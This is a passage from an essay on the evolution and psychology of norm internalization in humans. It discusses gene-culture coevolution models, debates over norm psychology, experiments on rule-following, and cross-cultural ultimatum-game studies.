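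Gintis argues that people need to internalize useful norms because they pursue whatever their reward function makes desirable, rather than fitness. Without internalizing a norm, they may not follow it even when it would benefit them. Selection adjusts inherited rewards slowly, so those rewards become a poor guide to fitness when the environment changes quickly, as it did when culture and social life grew more complex. For example, a farmer with a forager's impatience might eat his seed grain in a hungry spring, while a neighbour who has come to value thrift for its own sake saves hers. He could copy her, and may know that people who save their grain raise more children, but he wants the meal more.

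In the first section, a dislike of thirst raised the computer agent's fitness because learning within one lifetime was slow. Similarly, a norm supplies a helpful desire because genetic change is slow. Rigoli and Lennon describe a common view among scholars of cultural evolution that culture lets a population adapt to a new environment much faster than natural selection does.

In Gintis's model, the allele reduces its carriers' fitness by a fraction u, because the capacity needs machinery in the brain. The norm raises fitness by a fraction t. One copy of the allele is enough to give a person the capacity, and a person without the allele can never acquire the norm. The last column uses the values from his simulations, t = 0.3 and u = 0.05.

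| | Fitness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot internalize norms | 1 | 1 |
| Can internalize, but has not acquired the norm | 1 − u | 0.95 |
| Has internalized the norm | (1 − u)(1 + t) | 1.235 |

Once everyone has internalized the norm, natural selection easily maintains the capacity to internalize norms, because a child born without it has a fitness of 1 among people with a fitness of 1.235. Gintis could not fully prove that this state is stable, but it never broke down in his many simulations.

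It is much harder for the allele to spread when it is rare. A carrier who keeps the norm will almost certainly have children with someone who has neither the allele nor the norm. Half of their children inherit the allele, and half of those take after the parent who keeps the norm, so only a quarter receive both. An average couple in a stable population has two children, and this couple has 2(1 − u)(1 + t). The number of carriers who keep the norm therefore grows only if a quarter of that is more than 1, or

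(1 + t)(1 − u) > 2

With u = 0.05, internalization would take over from any starting point once t exceeded about 1.1, which means the norm would have to more than double its followers' fitness. If the norm multiplies their fitness by only 1.235, internalization will persist in a population that already has it but won't take hold in one that doesn't.

Few norms can be that useful, but Gintis describes other ways the allele could spread. People may tend to have children with others of their own type. If they do so with probability z, the condition becomes (1 + t)(1 − u)(1 + z) > 2, and in the example z would have to be above 0.62. Parents may also pass on the norm more than half the time. If every child with the allele acquired the norm whenever one parent kept it, half the children would receive both, and (1 + t)(1 − u) would only have to be above 1. Or the allele may have had some other benefit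 that outweighed its cost from the start, so it could spread before there were any norms worth internalizing.

### How a costly norm can hitchhike

Once people can internalize useful norms, they can internalize others. Gintis adds an altruistic norm that helps the group but reduces each follower's fitness by a fraction s. Children may learn it from their parents or from teachers, elders and neighbours. He writes γ for the strength of this outside teaching. When everyone else follows the norm, γ is the proportion of children who learn it from non-parents after failing to learn it at home.

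The altruistic norm persists if s < γ. If s = 0.05 and γ = 0.3, a person who ignores the norm has 1/0.95 = 1.053 times as many children as a follower, so the norm would slowly disappear if only parents taught it. But other adults convert 30% of the children who would have gone without it, so for every person who ignores the norm in one generation, there are 1.053 × 0.7 = 0.74 in the next. If other adults converted only 3% of these children, there would be 1.053 × 0.97 = 1.02, and the norm would decay.

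The altruistic norm must also leave internalizers fitter overall than people who can't internalize anything, which is Simon's condition that the tax must not exceed the benefit. In the example, internalizers' fitness is 1.235 × 0.95 = 1.17, compared with 1 for people who can't internalize. With s = 0.25 it would be 0.93. Outside teaching at γ = 0.3 could still maintain the norm among people capable of learning it, but selection would begin to favour people who weren't capable of learning it.

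Critics of such models complain that real people don't absorb whatever their elders teach them. Gintis agreed, and he let people switch to the behaviour of others who were doing better. If α is the strength of this tendency, the altruistic norm is stable only when

α < (γ − s)/(1 − γ)

For s = 0.05 and γ = 0.3 the limit is about 0.36, and for s = 0.2 it drops to 0.14. So people can be fairly alert to their own advantage and still keep an altruistic norm that demands a small sacrifice, but they can keep one that demands a large sacrifice only if they largely ignore how others are doing. Gintis uses this to explain why no society has lasted long on the principle that people should give according to their ability and take according to their need.

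A duty that requires a large sacrifice can survive if people internalize a norm of punishing those who neglect it. Suppose each person who contributes to the group loses 0.4, which is too much for a norm with γ = 0.3 to survive. Suppose also that 80% of the group are willing to punish, only 2% shirk, and the punishers share the burden of imposing a penalty of 0.4 on each shirker. Each punisher then loses only 0.02 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.01, so the norm of punishing is easily stable, and everyone else contributes for fear of being punished.

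The hitchhiking norm in this argument doesn't have to be good for anyone. Gintis says that groups could also internalize harmful norms, and he relies on competition between groups to remove them. He simulated 256 groups of 100 people. Each group had its own norm, and the norms ranged from very harmful to very helpful to the group. After 100 rounds, more than 85% of people followed an altruistic norm, up from about 10%, and no group with a harmful norm survived. Most of this change happened because successful groups grew faster, which didn't require any groups to die out. But about a quarter of the people in every group carried the internalization allele from the start, so the simulation shows which norms internalizers would end up with but is weaker evidence of how the capacity first became common.

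The biggest doubt about hitchhiking is whether people are unable to tell norms that help them from norms that harm them. A mutation that let its carriers reject the harmful ones would seem to be a great advantage. Gintis replies that norms have no visible mark by which a gene could sort them, and that if people became immune to one altruistic norm, others would take its place. This is plausible for a rule about diet or ritual, but less so for the cases that most need explaining. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, object that many altruistic acts obviously put the person at a disadvantage, such as going to war or passing up a chance to steal. They think people are more likely to copy others when choosing among options they know little about. If so, hitchhiking explains small and hidden sacrifices better than large ones.

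### Putting a norm into the utility function

Gintis's people either internalize a norm or don't. Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson treated internalization as a matter of degree in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (2017). In their model each person chooses the action with the highest utility, a number for how desirable the action is to that person. Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, set out the function in a simple form:

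u = (1 − η)π + vηx

Here π is the material payoff, x is 1 if the person follows the norm and 0 otherwise, and v is the normative value of following it. The inherited trait η, between 0 and 1, measures how far the person internalizes norms. Someone with η = 0 is "undersocialized" and cares only about the payoff, while someone with η = 1 is "oversocialized" and cares only about the norm.

The hunter from the first section illustrates how this affects behaviour. He has ten portions that nobody else knows about, the norm is to give four, and v = 5. Each portion is worth 1 to him on an ordinary night and 2 when his children are hungry. Each cell shows the utility of giving four portions, then the utility of keeping all ten.

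| η | Ordinary night | Hungry children |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 or 10: keeps | 12 or 20: keeps |
| 0.3 | 5.7 or 7: keeps | 9.9 or 14: keeps |
| 0.5 | 5.5 or 5: gives | 8.5 or 10: keeps |
| 1 | 5 or 0: gives | 5 or 0: gives |

On an ordinary night he gives if η is above 4/9. A man with η = 0.3 has partly internalized the norm, but he doesn't give, so in the dark he behaves like a man who hasn't internalized it at all. Only the oversocialized man follows the custom even when it means his children go hungry.

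Selection acts on payoffs, not utility. The man with η = 0.5 gets satisfaction from keeping the norm, but he takes home six portions of food while the undersocialized man takes home ten. Selection within a group therefore tends to lower η, but η can rise if people with a higher η make their whole group more successful.

Gavrilets and Richerson started their simulations with people who hardly cared about norms, and found that internalization evolved under a wide range of conditions. Most often, people ended up with intermediate levels of internalization. In some cases, a few people became oversocialized, willing to make extreme sacrifices for the group, and a few weren't affected by norms at all. Internalization evolved much more easily when the group's norm promoted punishing free riders, who share in what the group produces without contributing. A norm that promoted only taking part had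 little effect.

### Why praising cooperation can fail

Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, examined this difference in more detail. They simulated 500 groups of 16 people over 40 rounds of a task in which cooperators gave up some of their own payoff to produce benefits that everyone shared. People could also give up payoff to punish those who didn't cooperate. They occasionally reconsidered their behaviour and chose whatever gave them the highest utility, given what the others had done in the previous round.

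The norm gave one value to cooperating and another to punishing, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. Kido and Takezawa ran each of the 121 combinations 25 times, for 30,000 generations per run. The inherited weight on the norm began between 0 and 0.05. After each generation, groups left copies of themselves in proportion to how much their members had cooperated. Individuals within the surviving groups then reproduced according to their payoffs, and half of each group's members moved elsewhere.

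When the norm valued punishing highly enough relative to cooperating, the weight people gave the norm rose to between 0.2 and 0.4, and more than 80% of them cooperated. Cooperation evolved reliably when both values were 0.5. When Kido and Takezawa raised the value of cooperating to 1 and left punishing at 0.5, cooperation fell to about 3% of people, and internalization tended not to evolve.

When a norm places a high value on cooperating, the capacity to internalize norms probably disappears before it can do any good because internalizers become easy to exploit. Even people who have internalized the norm only weakly will contribute to a group that gives nothing back, so the free riders in that group have more children. A punisher is also worse off for punishing, but changes what is profitable for the other 15 people in the group. In the successful groups, Kido and Takezawa found a mixture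 of "vigilantes", who had strongly internalized the norm of punishing, and selfish people who cooperated to avoid punishment. Once more than half of a group punished, nearly everyone in it cooperated.

In one typical run, the weight on the norm rose slowly for about 1,200 generations while little else seemed to change. Then, within about 100 generations, groups came to differ greatly in how much they cooperated, and cooperation spread through the whole population. Genetic differences between groups stayed small throughout, as the theory of cultural group selection predicts.

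Kido and Takezawa also gave their simulated people a second inherited trait, conformity, which was a wish to do what most of their group did. Conformity never evolved from a low starting level, because following the majority is no advantage in a group of free riders. But real people may have been conformists already, since copying the majority is a good way to learn about food or tools. When the simulations started with a moderate level of conformity, cooperation evolved under many more norms. Even the norm that had led to 3% cooperation now led to more than 70%. In many runs, conformity sustained cooperation in the first cooperative groups, and punishment replaced conformity over thousands of generations.

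### What the models take for granted

Both of these models include competition between groups, and the competition in Kido and Takezawa's is severe. Each new generation of groups is drawn at random from the old one, with more successful groups more likely to be picked. Even if all 500 groups did equally well, chance would leave about 37% of them without a successor. That is more than the highest rate in the New Guinea ethnographies described earlier, and there the members of a scattered group usually found refuge and could have children elsewhere. In the simulation, the members of a group without a successor leave no descendants. The results show that internalization can evolve under strong selection between groups, but not that our ancestors experienced selection that strong.

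Gintis's model is less exposed to this objection, because norms that benefit the individual more than make up for the fitness lost to the capacity to internalize. Group competition only helps determine which other norms people also internalize. However, the model assumes the individual benefit instead of deriving it. If people without the allele could get most of t by following useful norms for their own reasons, the allele's advantage would shrink. With t at 0.3, they would need only about four fifths of the benefit (0.235 of 0.3) to do as well as internalizers, because the capacity itself lowers internalizers' fitness.

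Kido and Takezawa also assume that the norm stays the same. It never discourages cooperation, and it keeps the same values for 30,000 generations, or about 750,000 years at 25 years per generation. No human norm is known to have lasted anywhere near that long. In *Modelling social norms*, Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024) note that models of this type usually leave out changes in norms. *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* (2025) is one attempt to model such changes together with behaviour.

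The assumption matters because the reason to have open-ended goals was that culture changes quickly. Odouard and colleagues let the norm be whatever most of the group does, so people can internalize selfishness as easily as cooperation. In their simulations, group members share a common benefit, but anyone caught not contributing gets no share. On average, half of all actions go unseen, and people know how likely they are to be caught. Most contribute only when the risk is high enough. Internalizers gradually become willing to contribute even when unseen if the majority contributes, and lose that willingness over time if it doesn't.

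Internalizers began as 2% of the population and never became a majority. Their average share ranged from almost zero to a third, and they made the most difference when it was about 10%. They didn't always cooperate more than other people. But when the benefits of cooperation were moderate, their presence usually at least doubled the amount of cooperation beyond what people did by mistake, mostly because others cooperated more. Groups with many internalizers tended towards very high or very low cooperation, which gave selection between groups more variation to act on. In one of the two versions of the model, internalizers also helped to restart cooperation after it had collapsed. Odouard and colleagues found that when a population was in a slump, it was in one lasting more than 3,000 rounds 33% of the time without internalizers and 3% of the time with them.

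These results suggest a different picture of human nature from the one in Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations. Most people may internalize norms to a moderate degree if the norms are fixed and groups promote punishment. But if norms follow the majority, evolution may produce a few people who truly internalize them and many who calculate whether to follow them. The two populations could look equally well behaved in public.

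Results also depend on how behaviour passes between generations. In Kido and Takezawa's model, each generation starts with random behaviour. When they had children start with their parents' behaviour instead, strong conformity kept groups of free riders from changing, so cooperation could not get started. In Gintis's model, some children who would otherwise learn the useful norm fail to do so, and internalization is in danger unless the proportion who fail is smaller than t, the norm's fitness benefit. For example, a norm that raises fitness by 5% can't survive if 10% of those children fail to learn it. These models mostly represent learning as a probability, so a fuller theory would have to explain how children learn norms.

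Social rank also affects whether internalization evolves. Lozano and colleagues added fights in which the winner takes the loser's share of what the group has produced. When early winners could gain an unlimited advantage, a few people exploited the rest and internalization hardly evolved, because the people who might have gained from it rarely reproduced. When ranks had a ceiling and people in groups of eight moved up and down, average internalization reached about 0.4 and between 70% and 90% of people cooperated. Both were lower in groups of 24, where the ceiling was also higher. So such models don't predict internalization in every human society, and they explain it best in small groups where nobody keeps a high rank for long.

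### Other reasons to care about norms

A utility function can contain a norm without the person having internalized it. Alger, Gavrilets and Durkee (2024), in *Proximate and ultimate drivers of norms and norm change*, separate several motives that simpler models combine:

u = π − A₁(x − y)² − A₂(x − ỹ)² − A₃(x − x̃)² − A₄(x − G)²

Here x is what the person does, such as the number of portions he gives. He may dislike departing from what he thinks is right (y), from what he believes others think he should do (ỹ), from what he expects others to do (x̃), or from what an authority prescribes (G). The weights A₁ to A₄ measure how much each of these matters to him, in that order. If only A₂ is large, a hunter who believes his neighbours think he should give four portions will give four, and will drop to two as soon as he believes they think two is enough. But if A₁ is large and y is four, he will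 resist dropping to two. So selection for sensitivity to other people's opinions would not be enough to explain internalization.

Alger and colleagues also offer an explanation of y that gives culture a smaller role. When people who share recent ancestors often interact, selection can favour judging an act by what would happen if everyone did it. Rules against murder and theft might have arisen this way long ago. Their models cover cultural as well as genetic transmission, so they don't show that such rules are inborn. But a general preference for acts that would be good if everybody did them could lead a hunter to share meat even if nobody taught him to. It would do less to explain why the right number is four in one camp and two in the next, unless game is scarcer in one of them.

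People may also have gained from internalizing norms because it made others more likely to choose them as partners. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* argues that where cooperation depends on sharing food, it makes sense to prefer partners who find sharing rewarding in itself. A hunter who shares only when watched is a risky companion on a long trip. If people could recognize a hunter who would share unobserved, he would find partners more easily, which would benefit him and not just his group. Because motives are invisible and selfish people can pretend, people would have to rely on signs that are hard to fake. If they managed it, selection could have favoured a capacity to care about whatever the local partners cared about.

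## How a norm becomes something a person wants for its own sake

The hunter who leaves four portions in the dark had to learn the custom. The genetic models treat this learning as a probability that a boy will grow up wanting to give. Psychologists have tried to work out the steps that take him from not knowing the custom to wanting to follow it.

*How we learn social norms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into three stages. First, the boy collects clues by seeing how much his uncle gives and hearing what his aunts mutter about a neighbour, and he guesses a rule, perhaps that a good hunter gives three portions. Then he acts on the guess, and other people react. Three portions bring a frown, so he tries four, and he keeps adjusting until the reactions no longer surprise him. Finally, he internalizes the norm.

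The third stage matters most for values, and Zhang and colleagues concede that it is unclear how the mind stores an internalized norm. They suggest that the boy may add the norm to his own moral values, remember it as what most people do, or use it as a default when he is unsure. He clearly wants to give for its own sake only in the first case. In the second, he would presumably stop once he learned that most hunters had stopped, and in the third, he gives out of habit.

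### What norm psychology takes in and produces

Chudek and Henrich (2011) argue in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality* that humans have an evolved norm psychology, a set of mental capacities for working out a community's rules, remembering them, following them and dealing with people who break them. Learners work out the rules from the behaviour of the people they prefer to copy, such as the successful, the prestigious and the majority.

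From this the boy learns the rule and acquires motives to follow and enforce it. He notices when a neighbour gives too little, and he disapproves and may punish or avoid the man. He feels ashamed at the thought of falling short himself. If he does fall short, he feels guilty and wants to make amends, and if he lives up to the rule, he feels proud.

Chudek and Henrich hold that people evolved the capacities for learning norms but learn the content, including anything about meat or the number four. As the members of early groups became more alike in their habits, a person lost more by not conforming, so selection favoured people who could spot common practices and adopt them. Once communities also punished rule-breakers, selection favoured people who learned the rules fast and disliked breaking them. Internalization helps because someone who calculates each time whether he can break a rule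 without being punished will sometimes calculate wrongly.

This account mostly describes what the mind can do and why selection would have favoured it. It doesn't explain how a rule the boy remembers becomes something he wants. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich had sketched a similar system in 2006, with one mechanism that infers rules and another that stores them and generates the motivation to comply. In their sketch, any stored rule comes with a motive to follow it, which is the step that needs explaining.

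### Children who correct a puppet

Young children pick up rules easily. In one type of experiment, a child of about three watches an adult do something with an object, and then a puppet does it differently. Children often object, saying things like "No, it does not go like this!", although nobody has told them there is a rule. Some children intervene as early as 18 months. Children also copy pointless steps in an adult's procedure even when they are able to leave them out, while chimpanzees skip them. Chudek and Henrich cite studies in which children learned a norm of helping by watching others, imposed it on other children, and still remembered it weeks or months later.

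In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) explains the protests more simply. Children, like other animals, tend to prefer what is familiar, so a child who has just seen an object go in one place may find it unpleasant to see it go in another. Adults have often rewarded her for copying them, so she may also expect to miss out on their approval. And she has learned that saying "No!" and "must" is a good way to change what someone else is doing. Heyes adds that one adult doing something once, with no sign that anyone approves, is poor evidence of a social rule.

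Experimenters could test the two explanations by first rewarding children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If Heyes is right, those children should scold the puppet for copying the adult. If children instead infer rules from what adults do, the training should make little difference.

The developmental psychologists Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy replied that many such studies already control for how regular and familiar the actions are. They favour a third view, in which normative behaviour grows out of a distinctively human capacity to share goals and attention. This capacity is inherited but not specific to norms. In her response, *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (2022), Heyes grants that the controls exist but objects that researchers have rarely used them to test one theory directly against another.

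The protests are better evidence about learning than about values. A child who corrects a puppet expects a certain action and dislikes a departure from it, but her correction doesn't show whether she would perform the action herself when she is alone and would rather do something else. Chudek and Henrich themselves cite evidence that young children are motivated to conform in front of their peers.

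### Three ways for an outcome to acquire value

Rigoli and Lennon try to explain how people come to want to follow a norm for its own sake. They begin with innate incentives, which are outcomes that evolution has made people want or avoid, such as food, pain, company and the satisfaction of curiosity. Other outcomes start out neutral, and people learn to value them.

One way is direct conditioned reinforcement, in which a neutral outcome repeatedly comes just before something the person already wants. When the boy gives meat, people smile at him. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, illustrates this kind of learning with a standard equation:

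V(t + 1) = V(t) + α(R − V(t))

V is how much the boy values giving, R is the value of the reward that follows, and α is how fast he learns. If a smile is worth 10 and α is 0.2, the value of giving rises from 0 to 2 after the first gift, to 3.6 after the second and to about 8.9 after the tenth. He ends up valuing giving itself, and V contains no information about the rewards that produced it.

The best evidence that such a value can persist after the original reward loses its appeal is from the rats in the first section. They still worked for a visual cue after Parkinson and colleagues had put them off the sugar water it signalled. In an older experiment, rats learned that a visual cue preceded food and then that a tone preceded the cue. After the experimenters devalued the food, the rats stopped responding to the cue but kept responding to the tone. Rigoli infers that the further a learned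 value is from the original reward, the less it depends on that reward.

A difficulty with the equation is that the value shrinks when the reward stops, because R is then 0. This decline is called extinction, and ten gifts without a smile would take the value from 8.9 to below 1. A hunter who gave only in the dark should therefore gradually lose the wish to give. Our hunter also gives in daylight, where praise keeps restoring the value, but he could presumably learn to tell the two situations apart and lose the wish to give in the dark. Rigoli notes that responses that die out in one setting often return in another, and that people largely keep the ethical values they acquire in childhood and adolescence. Some learned ends may therefore last much longer than the equation implies, but researchers have not yet studied this kind of extinction systematically.

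In Rigoli and Lennon's second route, a person learns by watching someone else be rewarded. The boy watches his cousin give meat and receive the smiles. In a 1976 experiment by Arenson, some children saw other children get a visual cue followed by a reward. Later they were more likely than a control group to do something that produced the cue, even though no reward came with it. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that myths and folk tales can have the same effect, since a listener hears again and again what happens to the greedy and the brave. But as Rigoli acknowledges, these studies didn't test whether children still wanted the cue after the reward had lost its value, so they may have wanted it only because it had signalled a reward.

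It is also unclear how far other animals learn this way. In *Observing a trained demonstrator influences associative appetitive learning in rats*, rats that only watched a trained rat respond to a light did not learn to associate the light with food, although watching changed their behaviour when they were trained later. Heyes cites other experiments in which rats and birds did learn from seeing another animal rewarded.

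The third route, imitative incentive learning, requires no reward. The boy works out what his uncle is trying to achieve and comes to want it too. The main evidence is Greer and Singer-Dudek's experiment with plastic discs, described in the first section. The children couldn't see what their peers were doing when the discs arrived, and the discs never led to anything else. Rigoli considers this and similar studies the most compelling evidence so far, and concludes that the children wanted the discs as an end. That conclusion seems premature. The children may have thought the discs were useful, as noted earlier, or they might have hated to go without something other children had. It would help to show them that they can't exchange the discs for anything or impress anyone with them, and then see whether they still work to get them.

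Evidence from adults is no easier to interpret. In one study, reading about someone who was trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about it. Reading about the goal had apparently activated an existing desire rather than created a new one. Rigoli and Lennon raise the same doubt with the example of a man who copies a prestigious person's haircut. He may have come to like the haircut, or he may hope that it will make people like him. Rigoli and Lennon say that research has not established which is more common.

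A sound, a light or a disc is also very different from what people usually call their values, such as generosity or respect for tradition. Rigoli suggests that people may generalize. Someone who has learned to enjoy attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to his parents might unconsciously infer that he values tradition, and then pursue it in situations where nobody ever praised him. Rigoli calls this speculative. Without some such process, conditioned reinforcement could explain why the hunter likes handing over meat but not why he would think of himself as a generous man.

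### Heyes's alternative to an evolved norm psychology

Heyes also relies on conditioned reinforcement, but she uses it to argue that people don't need inherited mechanisms specifically for norms. Her example is a Victorian child who has to stand when an adult enters the room. At first the child stands because adults reward her with attention and smiles. After enough repetition, standing may become a reflex that is hard to stop. Or the sensation of standing up in that setting may itself become pleasant. The child values keeping the norm only in the second case, where she enjoys standing for its own sake.

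In middle childhood, explicit thought becomes more important. The child begins to see that other people expect her to stand, and she learns from conversation to reason about what is required, allowed or forbidden. Heyes calls this way of thinking a cognitive gadget and compares it with reading, which is complex, becomes automatic with practice, and is too recent to have been inherited genetically. On this view, the gadget also shapes feelings, so the boy's vague discomfort at keeping all the meat becomes guilt once he has learned to interpret it as guilt.

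Heyes cites evidence that children's surroundings contain plenty of material for learning all this. Children use more modal verbs (such as "must" and "may") if their parents do. Between the ages of 10 and 15, moral reasoning develops further in children whose parents and friends draw out their opinions in conversation. These are correlations, and they may partly reflect genes that children inherit from their parents.

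She also argues that a system dedicated to norms should not confuse what is common with what is right, yet children and adults regularly do. In one experiment, adults learned about an imaginary hunting tool, and their idea of its normal length blended the lengths they had seen most often with the lengths that were best for hunting. This confusion is harder to explain for Sripada and Stich than for Chudek and Henrich, who think that the first task of norm psychology was to pick up whatever most people did.

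Sterelny doubts that Heyes's gadget exists, because people may reason about norms just as they reason about everything else. Birch thinks there is an inherited skill specific to norms, which evolved as people learned difficult crafts such as toolmaking from one another. Birch and Theriault object that Heyes says far too little about feelings, including the felt pressure to do what a norm requires. She agrees that she neglected feelings, but suspects that her own experience in such cases is only a general sense of conflict, like being unable to decide whether to change queues in a supermarket. The omission is serious for a theory of values, which has to explain why breaking a norm can feel wrong even when it is safe.

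Another objection is that if explicit normative thinking was useful for long enough, selection should have favoured genes that made it easier to acquire, until it was no longer a gadget. Heyes replies with research on fear. Snakes attract people's attention more readily than flowers do, and this bias seems to be inherited, but people learn to fear both by the same process. She concludes that selection changed what people notice but not how they learn.

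### Brain scans and norm-keeping

Chudek and Henrich cite imaging studies in which cooperating, or punishing someone in accordance with a local norm, activated the brain's reward circuits much as receiving cash did. Breaking a promise or harming someone activated regions involved in cognitive control. Chudek and Henrich take this to mean that people have internalized the norms and have to think to break them.

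Heyes uses similar evidence to support the opposite theory. In several studies, people rated faces or pieces of music and then heard whether others agreed. Agreement activated the reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. Heyes takes this to suggest that people learn norms with the same machinery they use to learn about food or electric shocks. Vogel and Lockwood, who commented on her article, report that social and non-social learning can follow the same rule in partly different brain areas, so the location of the activity can't settle the dispute.

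Activity in the reward system also cannot show whether a person values the norm or the approval that usually follows. Rigoli knows of only one study of conditioned reinforcement that tried to draw this kind of distinction in the brain, and it used rats. In that study, the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, represented the link between a cue and food but not the value of the cue itself. Zhang and colleagues propose brain regions for collecting clues and for learning from feedback, but none for internalization.

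### Following a rule alone

A more direct test is whether people keep a rule when nobody else will know or care. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) gave online participants 20 units of money and took away one unit per second until they had moved a circle across the screen. There was a red light on the way. The researchers told participants that the fastest would earn the most, and that the rule was to wait until the light turned green. Waiting cost people about half of what they could have earned. They were anonymous, and jumping the light carried no penalty and hurt no one. Even so, 70% waited. When the researchers first checked that participants understood the payments, 58% did.

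Much of this could be conformity to what participants imagined others would do or think. Other participants therefore had to say what they would do if different numbers of people disapproved of jumping the light, or if different numbers waited.

| | Depending on how many disapprove | Depending on how many wait |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the rule | 19% | 20% |
| Follow it only if enough others do or disapprove | 30% | 31% |
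| Never follow it | 29% | 34% |
| No consistent pattern | 22% | 15% |

When Gächter and colleagues repeated the measurement, about 27% of participants followed the rule unconditionally, which they attribute to an intrinsic respect for rules. But the experimenters had announced the rule and recorded every move, so some participants may have followed it to please them. Heyes makes the same complaint about laboratory games in general, because the experimenter is always watching.

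The participants had also learned the rule only minutes earlier. Nobody had ever praised them for waiting at that light, so they can't have come to value waiting there in the way the boy might come to value giving four portions. If they wanted to obey for the sake of obeying, they probably valued something broader, such as following rules or being someone who follows them.

### New ends, or new objects for old ones

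A general wish to follow rules makes it harder to tell what culture adds. The hunter might want to give four portions, or he might want to do whatever his camp requires, which is currently to give four. In the second case, he already wanted to follow rules, and culture only supplied the rule. He would behave the same way in both cases until he moved to a camp where the custom was to give two.

According to social identity theory, he would probably adapt quickly. Kish Bar-On and Lamm (2023), in *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology*, contrast this theory with accounts based on internalization. Social identity theory holds that people follow norms to confirm that they belong to a group. One of its early proponents, the sociologist Francesca Cancian, collected anthropological evidence that people change their norms very quickly when they join a group with different ones. The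 Hadza who shared honey straws according to the custom of their current camp behaved consistently with this theory. If the theory is right, giving four is a means to belonging, which people everywhere want as an end. Kish Bar-On and Lamm think that both processes occur, and that acting as a member of a group can itself lead people to internalize its norms.

Selection might have given people a single lasting wish to keep the local norms, or a capacity to acquire a separate wish for each norm. Chudek and Henrich's theory is compatible with either. They write of norms becoming intrinsic motivations, which suggests the second, but most of their evidence would fit the first equally well.

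Rigoli and Lennon's account implies that people can acquire new ends. The boy needs an innate liking for smiles to learn to value giving, but once he has learned it, he no longer gives to get smiles, just as the rats did not press the lever to get sugar water. Imitative incentive learning would go further, because the boy could adopt an end from his uncle that had never brought either of them anything they innately wanted. In Heyes's account, early learning can create new ends in the same way as Rigoli and Lennon's first route, and culture then adds the idea of an obligation and the emotions that go with it. Culture therefore changes the kind of motive people have as well as what they want.

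To choose between these accounts, researchers would have to repeat Parkinson and colleagues' sugar water experiment with approval as the reward. They would teach people a norm by rewarding them with a group's approval, give them reason to stop caring what the group thought, and then see who still kept the norm in private. The experiments with cues and discs did not devalue the reward, so the case that people acquire new ends in this way still rests heavily on evidence from rats.

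## Evidence that culture changes what people value

Nobody has yet run the sugar water experiment with approval as the reward. Researchers have mostly given the same choice to people who grew up among different norms and compared what they chose. A difference in choices doesn't by itself show that the norms changed what people want. Suppose hunters in one camp give four portions and hunters in the next camp give two. Families in the first camp may have inherited more generous temperaments. Or hunters in both camps may want the same things, but those in the first give more because they expect harsher punishment for stinginess.

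A convincing study therefore has to rule out genes, present incentives and differences in belief as explanations. Researchers can help rule out genes by comparing people of similar ancestry, or people whose way of life someone else assigned. To help rule out incentives, they can put all participants in the same situation, where nobody the participants know can reward or punish them. Beliefs are the hardest to rule out, because people bring their expectations into a new situation along with their values.

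### The ultimatum game in 15 societies

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. Players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would settle on the smallest possible offer. University students usually offer half, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time.

In *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) report on ultimatum games played in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Players stayed anonymous to each other, played once and usually divided at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money in one society to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. In earlier studies of students, average offers had varied much less between countries.

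| Society | Average offer | Offers that its responders refused |
|---|---|---|
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |

The way people played the ultimatum game often resembled their daily life. Successful Aché hunters often leave their kill outside the camp for others to find, and the camp divides it equally among the other households. Most Aché proposers offered 40% or half. Hadza hunters share too, but some wait outside camp until nightfall to sneak meat into their shelters. Hadza proposers made low offers, which responders often refused. The Au even refused offers of more than half. In their villages, accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt.

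At least some of these differences are unlikely to be genetic. Achuar and Quichua people in one part of Ecuador often intermarry, yet Achuar proposers offered 43% on average and Quichua proposers 25%. In Chile, Mapuche farmers and their non-Mapuche neighbours have intermarried for over a century, yet in a game where players could contribute to a common pot, the Mapuche gave 33% and their neighbours 58%. Each group in these comparisons had only 12 to 15 people, and the Chilean difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

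Among the Hadza, proposers in the largest camp offered 40%, compared with 27% in the smaller camps. People move between camps all the time, so the difference is unlikely to come from genes or from values that people acquired in childhood and kept. The Hadza seem to have adjusted to the camp they were in.

### Generosity or fear of refusal

A proposer who wants only money may still make a generous offer if he expects the responder to refuse a low one. Suppose he has ten coins and is sure that she would accept four, leaving him six. If he offers one coin and thinks she has an even chance of accepting, he can expect 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 coins, so he should offer four. If he thinks her chance of accepting is 90%, he can expect 8.1, so he should offer one. Two equally selfish proposers could therefore offer 40% and 10% because they hold different beliefs about responders.

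Henrich and colleagues had enough data for only some of the societies to calculate which offer would have earned the proposer the most, given how often people there actually refused. In about half of those societies, the average offer was clearly higher than that. But proposers didn't know the refusal rates, and in six societies the average offer was only slightly above the best offer for someone very pessimistic about them. Among the Mapuche, for example, the average offer was 33.5% and the pessimist's best offer was 33%. Henrich and colleagues accept that pessimism and a dislike of unknown risks could explain why offers were so high.

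The comparison in Ecuador has the same weakness. The researcher paired Achuar and Quichua players at random, so proposers from both peoples faced the same risk of refusal. That rules out a difference in incentives, but the Achuar may still have expected more refusals than the Quichua did.

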